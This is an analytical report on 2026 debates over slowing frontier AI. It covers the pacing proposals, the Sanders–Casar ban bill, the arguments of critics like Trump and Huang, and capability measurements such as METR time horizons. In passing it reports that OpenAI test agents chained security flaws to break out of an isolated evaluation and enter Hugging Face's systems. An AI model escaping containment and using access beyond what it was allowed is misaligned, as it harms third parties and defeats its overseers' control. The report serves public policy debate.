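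Some of these positions were not as new as they seemed. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would pause too, and Amodei had said something similar in February, according to Sanders's office. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A person could sign it without wanting a slowdown yet. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, went further. He compared the coming explosion in AI's abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people had to coordinate to slow down to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

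### A ban

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one.

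In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which presumably means dissolving them. They compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also require the US to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

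According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders argued that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. The argument is awkward for Amodei because he supplies much of the evidence for it. He can reply that the risk depends on how people build AI and that using the time well would make it small. But that is a prediction about research nobody has done yet, and Sanders would rather not rely on it.

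Some people inside the industry also supported the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. But the bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress that couldn't agree on much milder rules.

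The bill's definitions are its biggest problem. It covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. A model that drafts contracts, fixes software and explains blood tests as well as ordinary professionals do isn't superintelligent in the usual sense, but a prosecutor might argue that it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill doesn't specify which humans or how many tasks.

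The bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. Amodei's essay partly supports this objection. He says the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, but that the picture today is totally different.

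The sponsors have a partial reply. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. According to the summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to fix an existing model instead of destroying it. A supporter could add that if today's models can already deceive people and help design weapons, that is a reason to act now. This is a fair argument for regulation, but people need to know whether using their software is a crime, and the sponsors would have to write a much narrower definition to make that clear.

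Some sympathetic critics objected to the permanent ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better. But he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone.

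In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, Reason reported. His reasons were probably practical. A ban on one way of developing AI wouldn't have to define human-level intelligence, and it could leave existing chatbots alone. It would also target the process that Amodei says is speeding everything up, so some of the industry might accept it.

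Even this narrower ban is hard to define. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a law with a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He says it would be dangerous for any company to attempt such self-improvement. But his engineers have used AI for years to filter training data and make calculations on their chips more efficient, and a careless ban would outlaw that too.

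He would draw the line with a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. If a company finished such a model on 1 March, its researchers would have to keep using the older one until May. Lifland likes the idea but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. It would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. He stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, a waiting period is much weaker than the ban Casar wants, even though both target the same process.

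### Whether the rules serve the companies that ask for them

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to get rules that serve its own interests.

Suppose a team of evaluators and the related paperwork cost $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $20 million would have to sell itself or close. To avoid this, legislators have written some bills that apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to another article in Lawfare. Start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden.

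Dave Karpf makes the same charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), though he thinks Amodei is sincere. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and that its proposals would require everyone else to do what it already does. But he wants the government to regulate the industry much more strictly, whereas Sacks had been promoting the argument that slowing down lets America's adversaries catch up.

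Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level posts at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work beside, who have the same skills, they will eventually apply to work there. But if Anthropic's backers pay them properly, they will depend on those backers. Amodei cites the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent. Karpf answers that banks admit them only because the government requires it. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

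Amodei agrees with some of this, since his first essay asked governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has also proposed that each large developer hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system would rate and assign the evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one, although evaluators could still hope for a later job at an AI company.

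His November essay goes further, proposing that the government be able to block both a model's release and its use inside the company. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free in most areas to pass stricter laws, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. These would be odd requests if he only wanted to keep competitors out.

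Still, pacing could protect the leaders even if nobody intends it to. If every company has to slow down, the one in front tends to stay in front, and Amodei says that developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need an exemption before it addresses safety. He is right about things a company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators, but a joint limit on speed might require one.

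Critics also complain that Anthropic calls for restraint while it keeps releasing models. On 1 September, eleven days before the essay, it began supplying a restricted version of its Fable 5.1 model to approved organisations. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, while Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

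Amodei replies that pacing never meant halting, and that a leading company can encourage the others to adopt better practices. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those firms then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing others into both, and that Amodei concedes a company can set an example while in second place.

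New releases are a poor measure of restraint. OpenAI says the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one that it never meant to release. A company could stop selling new models and still use them to build stronger ones, which is probably more dangerous than selling them. Amodei's waiting period at least applies to this internal use, and Anthropic says it will try a 14-day version.

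### Who should decide

Harari wants voters to choose how AI develops. Amodei also says society must have a say and that slowing down would give it time to deliberate. But he starts with commitments companies can make and asks governments to make them compulsory afterwards. Casar objects to that order, saying no other industry gets to make voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

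Musk doubts that someone in government without deep technical knowledge can judge whether a model is safe to release, and thinks competitors have the skill and motive to find one another's faults. They may have the skill, but they also share an interest in keeping outsiders away. People affected by the models may also care about things that no laboratory tests, such as who can still get a loan. Nadella said the matter "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and wanted many countries and academics involved.

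Amodei's plan reduces the need for the trust that Harari says is missing, because a company could check whether its rival is keeping its promises. Harari asked for the same thing between countries when he spoke in Shanghai. But most of these proposals leave the main decisions to American companies or officials. Sanders's bill would put a department in Washington in charge and use export controls to enforce its decision abroad. Harari's listeners in Taiwan, where the chips are made, couldn't vote on it.

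## The case for pressing on

On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

Some other opponents of a slowdown think developers can fix AI's failures the way engineers fix everything else. Others worry about the patients who would die waiting for a cure, or think that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. A good reply to one of these arguments often doesn't answer the others.

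### National rivalry

AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that Trump worried about giving up America's edge over China and thought winning would help address the risks. The second point is serious, because if AI is dangerous, it matters which country leads. The leader can test the strongest models first and has more say over the rules. Trump accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen".

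He was blunter the next day, writing on social media that there was a disgusting plot against AI and data centres and that only China would welcome it, according to 정승필's *역겨운 음모, 中만 반겨* (2026), a South Korean news report. He wrote that the safeguard AI needs is a strong and wise president, and that the government already has enough power to deal with AI companies that break the law.

That same day, Trump phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was giving an interview on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and Huang put him on speakerphone. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said (Scribner, 2026, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*). He added that the opposition to AI could come from political people and "could also be China" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*). He gave no evidence of a Chinese role in the quoted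 remarks.

Trump's argument assumes that the best AI will bring lasting power and that China will keep going if America slows down. It doesn't depend on the plot. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought global cooperation on AI safety was unlikely before a major incident, which supports the assumption about China.

Amodei's answer is to slow down by less than the American lead. If American companies are nine months ahead and give up four months for safety work, they are still five months ahead. But they can use those four months only once, and they might need them more in 2028 than in 2026. They could also be wrong about the size of their lead.

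A deeper objection is that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes the winner controls the AI. If an American company builds a system that nobody can control, the United States hasn't won anything. So the rivalry argument depends on how likely loss of control is. Racing makes sense if the chance is tiny. At 10%, both countries would be better off in a slower race, though each would still like the other to slow down first.

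Trump's point about existing powers has a similar weakness. Prosecutors can punish a company after its AI does damage, and the threat of punishment may make its managers more careful. But OpenAI didn't tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, and no court could reverse a lasting loss of control over AI.

### Failures as an engineering problem

Huang agreed with Trump on the phone, but he made his own case more carefully. He has an interest in pressing on, since Nvidia is a major supplier of the chips that run advanced AI models. A week earlier, he had suggested that some of the alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for the security business.

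At the summit Huang called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science". According to the Taiwanese columnist 夏一新 (2026), in *AI真的失控了嗎？*, Huang wanted developers to respond to accidents by first finding the *root cause*, the underlying fault that set off the rest, as engineers do when a bridge or an engine fails. They should then improve the system through test environments, continuous monitoring, safety evaluations and outside audits. He preferred this approach to telling a whole industry to slow down.

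Huang also thinks people have weaponized the phrase "recursive self-improvement", making ordinary engineering sound as if it must spiral out of control. According to 龙玥's *黄仁勋发声* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, he described recursive self-improvement as a collection of sensible techniques. A model can build up skills, review its own answers and learn from AI-generated data. Engineers can also improve a model through low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of adjustable numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. Later they can use the accumulated experience to retrain the original. Huang said a company can do all of this internally but has to evaluate and test a product before releasing it.

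In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a similar outlook in more academic form. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Huang and Amodei disagree less than their slogans suggest, because both want outsiders to check AI companies. Huang praised Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, for his "great courage", and said companies should pause or pace themselves if they feel out of control. But he opposes slowing everybody. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026) reports him saying that the panic creates a false choice. The next day, he told a conference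 in San Francisco to "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

The Hugging Face attack is a problem for Huang's premise that testing before release keeps people in control, because it happened during testing. According to 夏一新, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in July with agents that were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment. The agents linked several security flaws together, got network access and entered Hugging Face's systems. Huang should know the case well because, according to 龙玥, Nvidia has bought Hugging Face.

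Huang could reply that root-cause analysis is meant for this kind of accident, and that OpenAI can find the flaws, fix them and build a better test environment. That's a good reply for accidents of this size. Aviation became safe partly because investigators took crashes apart and airlines fixed what they found, but a crash leaves everyone else alive to learn from it. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) calls slowing down the right decision, though practically and politically hard, and its headline is the obvious objection to learning from failure. Huang's method will work if AI's failures start small and leave people enough time between them to make repairs, but not if the first really serious failure leaves no one to learn from it.

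### Forecasts that failed

Huang also criticized the forecasters' record. He listed predictions that AI would replace radiologists within five years, write 90% of code within six to twelve months, and eliminate half of entry-level jobs within six to nine months. He said all of them were wrong, and that the world needs more radiologists than ever. He mentioned models that people once considered too dangerous to release, including GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

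The criticism of the forecast about radiologists is fair. The forecast about code looks premature rather than wrong, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. But most of these forecasts were about how quickly employers would use AI, and none was about people losing control of it. They are a reason to distrust anyone's predicted dates, including Harari's, though they don't justify Huang's much bolder claim that all the scientific evidence points the other way.

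In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists past predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister was among those who expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, largely because of chemical weapons, but armies hardly used them in that war. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving towards a nuclear third world war.

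A list like this can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. However, people would have survived many of the disasters Mueller mentions, and those didn't happen either, so his list is some evidence that experts exaggerate. How strong that evidence is depends on why the disasters didn't happen. If fear of nuclear war helped prevent it, for example by making leaders more careful, Morgenthau's prediction failed partly because people took predictions like it seriously.

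The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman draws the opposite conclusion from the record of past predictions. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) says that a small group of experts has been making outlandish predictions for ten years and has been right, while reasonable-sounding critics kept saying AI wouldn't get any better. Like Huang, he has picked the other side's worst guesses. Experts who were right about how fast AI improves could also still be wrong about whether it will kill anyone. His argument therefore hardly applies to Huang, who doesn't think AI is hype and told an interviewer at the summit that he thought artificial general intelligence had arrived.

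### Ferguson's objection to pacing

Niall Ferguson dislikes the rush to slow down but, unlike Trump and Huang, takes the danger seriously. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) calls pacing a "nonrational decision". He thinks the chance of a rational decision usually falls to zero when everyone starts talking about an issue, and he sees the overnight agreement among rival bosses as another bad sign.

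Ferguson says readers needn't pay much attention to Coxon and can also disregard Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He says people at Anthropic have talked like this for years and that it used to help them raise money. But he tells readers to pay attention to the recent evidence of what Anthropic's and OpenAI's models can do in pursuit of an objective. He calls this evidence "truly mind-blowing" and thinks it is Anthropic's real reason for wanting to slow down.

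The essay also quotes David Sacks, who accuses the companies of wanting a cartel and says they would face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a huge cyberattack. Ferguson presents this as the techno-optimists' view.

Ferguson's suspicion of sudden agreement is reasonable as a rule of thumb, but his own essay supplies an innocent explanation. If the evidence is as startling as he says, rivals who saw it at about the same time might all rationally change their minds that week. He objects to how the companies reached their decision, which could be a good one even if they made it hastily.

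He also asked five chatbots for the probability that AI will kill all humans within ten years, and concluded that their estimates ranged from below 10% to above 50%. None of the five gave an estimate of its own above about 10%. The higher figure comes from Google's Gemini, which declined to give a number and instead described what researchers think. Chatbots learn from published opinions, so polling them adds very little.

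Ferguson already thought in 2023 that a six-month pause on AI would achieve little. In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, he compared AI to nuclear weapons and biological warfare, fields where people knew very early how enormous a catastrophe could be. In his June 2026 paper, he saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI.

### The cost of delay

A slowdown could harm people too. Trump told the summit that data centres make people and states rich, and called them the oil of the next 20 to 25 years. Huang said self-driving cars have a tenth as many accidents as human drivers. He also said AI is already superhuman at designing proteins and at *virtual screening*, in which a computer sorts through possible drug molecules before anyone makes them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also expects that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and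 economic development.

As a rough example, with made-up numbers for the drug, suppose virtual screening finds a heart drug that will save 100,000 lives a year once doctors use it widely, and a slowdown delays frontier models by a year. The slowdown doesn't delay the drug if today's models can find the molecule, because the drug is already on its way to clinical trials. But if only next year's model can find it, every later step happens a year late, and about 100,000 people die who would have lived.

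The extra year might also make AI safer. With about 8 billion people in the world, lowering the chance that everyone dies by one in 80,000 would save 100,000 lives on average, which makes one drug a weak argument for speed.

But someone who wants to press on can reasonably say that one drug is far too modest an example. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent a third of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths, and the slowdown would have to reduce the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point to save as many lives in expectation. If AI eventually made a world economy of about $120 trillion a year 10% bigger, a year's delay would also cost about $12 trillion in income.

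Whether a quarter of a percentage point is a lot to ask of a slowdown depends on how big the risk is. On Hubinger's estimate of 10%, a slowdown would only have to remove a fortieth of the danger. Huang thinks such estimates are made up, so in his view the 20 million deaths would bring no gain in safety. The same would be true if China carried on and the danger stayed the same, so the deaths caused by delay strengthen the rivalry argument.

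By the same arithmetic, a permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose would be much worse, because the loss of 20 million lives would repeat every year. After 40 years the total would be 800 million, equal to the expected deaths from a 10% chance of killing everyone alive today.

All of this assumes that the benefits depend on more powerful general-purpose models, and Huang's examples count against that. He said he doesn't need a self-driving car to make him an omelette, only to drive. A country could slow the development of frontier models and still put safer cars on the road and use specialised programs to look for drugs. This argument is weaker for the biggest hopes. Curing most major diseases in five to ten years, which Amodei thinks is possible, may well require the kind of general scientific ability whose development he wants to slow.

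### Attention and present harms

In *Who Owns the Machines?*, software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) responds to a text from his father-in-law, a doctor, who asked whether he had heard how scared everyone was about AI. Duncan worries about cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure, and about a handful of companies using the fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology, rather than about a rogue superintelligence.

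Several other critics think extinction is the wrong subject. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. Hedges (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* that the greatest risk comes from the military-contracting capitalists behind AI, such as Altman and Musk, not from the technology.

In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) says elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. He tells the story of King Æthelred, who faced a Viking army in 1009 and organised three days of national prayer. The story supports Harari's warning at least as well as it supports Robbins's argument, because the Vikings were real and burned Oxford. Robbins also mentions that part of the great fleet Æthelred had built to defend England went rogue and raided the south coast.

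These critics say the industry profits from fear of AI. That may be true, and it's a good reason to check what companies say, but it doesn't make the danger any less real. Hedges's worry about who owns AI is a separate issue, and it would remain even if every system worked perfectly.

The other claim is that talk of extinction uses up attention that present harms need. Legislators have limited time, and they could spend a year on hearings about superintelligence without passing a law on hospital cybersecurity. But the two concerns don't always compete. Duncan fears cheap hacking, and Amodei fears a swarm of agents taking over the internet, so both have reason to want hospitals and power companies to fix their software. Ferry Biedermann raises both concerns in *Debating AI extinction in a jaded world* (2026). He says that what AI can do to societies now is worrying even without superintelligence.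 He also says that if knowledgeable people put the risk of extinction at around 10% within the decade, there should at least be an immediate moratorium on further deployment.

The two concerns are more likely to conflict over particular rules. A strict licensing law might make a catastrophe less likely but leave three companies in charge of AI, which would confirm Duncan's fear of being locked out. Anyone weighing such a law would have to decide which danger was worse.

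### Speeding up some uses and not others

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, rejects a general slowdown but wants only some kinds of AI to speed up. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records an interview with the Japanese programme *Hōdō 1930* in which Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang argued that translation should keep accelerating because it is known to be safe and helps countries coordinate. Tang considers some other systems further beyond our understanding than rockets, and would redirect computing power from those to areas known to be safe.

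Tang, like Huang, wants AI to be checked but doubts that checking can keep up. Societies had well over a decade to adjust their laws and habits to the internet and social media, while AI's abilities grow month by month. Each use also needs its own kind of check, since testers look for different faults in an AI that writes code than in one that persuades people. Programs that only fold proteins or only fold clothes are fairly easy to check. An AI that can do anything is the hardest to check when its owner isn't sure what it's for and lets it decide.

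Tang is also less worried than Amodei about some kinds of self-improvement. OpenAI's large model Sol handled the later training of a smaller one, Luna, with only brief instructions from researchers. Tang said this isn't necessarily very dangerous, because the small model usually can't do as much as the large one. People worry more about a large model training an even larger one.

Tang thinks irreversible harm is enough to justify action, even if it falls short of extinction. If an attack destroyed the video calls and shared documents that countries use to work together, the next pandemic could do dozens of times more harm. Tang contrasts this with the Morris worm, a self-replicating program that paralysed a large part of the early internet. The internet recovered, and people knew they had to improve their defences.

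The proposal answers part of the argument against delay, since translation and protein research could go faster while the riskiest work slowed down. But it would be hard to carry out, because the companies own most of the computing power and earn their money from general-purpose models. Tang doesn't explain in the interview who would make them use that power differently. Tang also faces Harari's problem of separating useful AI from dangerous AI, since general-purpose models are also very good at translation.

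It is also difficult to sort uses into safe and unsafe, as one of Tang's own examples shows. When chemists invented CFC refrigerants, people considered them safer than earlier ones because they were very unlikely to explode. People discovered only later that CFCs destroy the ozone layer.

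## How soon AI could surpass humans

Harari predicted that AI would surpass humans within a decade, but "surpass" can mean different things. AI could beat the best human at a single task, as it did at chess in 1997. It could do most paid work better than the people who now do it. Or it could be better than everyone at everything, including work that nobody has a good test for, such as choosing which scientific problem to spend five years on.

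CleanTechnica (2024) reports that Harari calls "human-level intelligence" a deeply misleading measure, because AI is becoming an alien kind of intelligence that can operate apart from human input. He compares using it to judging aeroplanes by whether they have reached bird-level flight. An airliner can't land on a branch or catch a fly, and probably never will, but it carries 300 people across an ocean. AI could likewise surpass humans without ever becoming human-level.

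The comparison fits today's models, which are very good at some things and poor at others. It also makes his deadline harder to test, because if AI never matches people at everything, there won't be a particular day when it overtakes them. So it's more useful to ask about particular kinds of work. Harari's argument depends on AI surpassing people in the work that gives them power, such as finance, law, planning and research, but not in trades such as plumbing.

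### Problems with checkable answers

AI scores on hard exams have risen sharply. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the earlier models answered without them, but that can't explain most of the rise. No single person knows enough fields to do well on the whole exam, although somebody knew the answer to each question.

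OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the games, said Astra played more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. That result is good evidence that AI can do more than repeat what it has read. OpenAI also reports that Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Although helping is weaker evidence than solving them alone, the model could not have copied answers that nobody had found yet.

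AI had surpassed humans at some individual tasks before Harari spoke, and the tasks are getting more impressive. But all these tests have answers that somebody can check. This matters because much of AI's recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can quickly check whether an answer is right. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

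### How long a task AI can finish

METR uses a measure closer to real work. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The agent's *time horizon* is the human time at which this chance is 50%.

The name "time horizon" is a bit misleading. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it measures how difficult a task an AI agent can manage, not how long the agent can work by itself. An agent with a five-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person five hours in one hour, or it might fail.

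GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached about five hours, and less than three months later Opus 4.6 reached about 12. By then METR was running out of hard tasks, so *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026).

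If the faster rate continues, AI would be finishing year-long software tasks in about 20 months, around the summer of 2028. A working year is about 50 working weeks, so getting there from week-long tasks takes between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes twice as long, the date moves only to spring 2030. By this measure, Harari's decade is longer than AI would need.

The starting point could be wrong, however, because in January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is little more than one doubling, or about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version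 of the analysis. The blogger couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found a different problem, which is that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one without improving much, while going from 30 minutes to five hours requires much more improvement. This makes the early part of METR's trend look less impressive. It affects the recent part less, since the leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago.

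The most serious objection, which METR itself raises, is that its tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how AI does at their real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

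Even a 41-fold error would delay the dates above by only about 19 months if real work improved as fast as the benchmarks. But Naam says real work is improving more slowly. OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the gap between benchmarks and real work will keep widening, and those dates are much too early. Four months at one company is a short record compared with several years of METR's data, but it covers real work, which is what people care about.

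### Ordinary work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks its own staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

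On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This preference may be the hardest fault to fix, because a model that can't recognise better work has trouble improving its own.

A score of 82% may not be good enough. Suppose a model writes a report with ten findings, and two of them are wrong. If the model can't identify which two, someone who knows the subject has to check all ten, which takes up the time the employer hoped to save.

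METR found something similar when it asked models to design new tests for AI. Its employees considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, said he wasn't surprised that the models fall short on open-ended tasks.

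It's hard to say how long this weakness will last. In June, METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. In September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than another recent Claude model on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. However, these tests come from two small research organisations, and most people also find it difficult to design a good AI evaluation.

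Routine office work is less demanding, and AI is improving at it quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor completed 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. Most offices wouldn't keep an assistant who failed more than a quarter of their tasks, but an employer might accept that failure rate from AI for work that is easy to check.

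None of these tests covers nursing, cooking or repairing a roof. "Most paid work" includes a great deal of such work, so AI could outperform every analyst and lawyer and still be far from able to do most jobs.

### AI that builds AI

How soon AI could surpass humans depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to build and each generation doubles the speed of research. If nothing else changes, the following generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole series fits into two years. But research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, the two effects cancel and every generation still takes 12 months. The disagreement about timing is largely about which effect is stronger.

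Anthropic has published an estimate of how much of this work AI already does. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants the public to see the pace of development. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its July 2026 records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then rated the AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

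By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a human supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The 26% figure may be too high because Claude was rating Claude, and Epoch found that models prefer their own work to better human work. The rise since February is probably more reliable, because a grader that is always too generous would have inflated the February figure too. The share also doesn't measure speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

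METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR had access to internal data and staff, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the argument. The public case relies mainly on an internal version of Epoch's benchmark index. Fable 5.2 and Astra look equal on this kind of measure, although they aren't equal at real work.

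Things other than AI can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI was contributing much less to research. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning.

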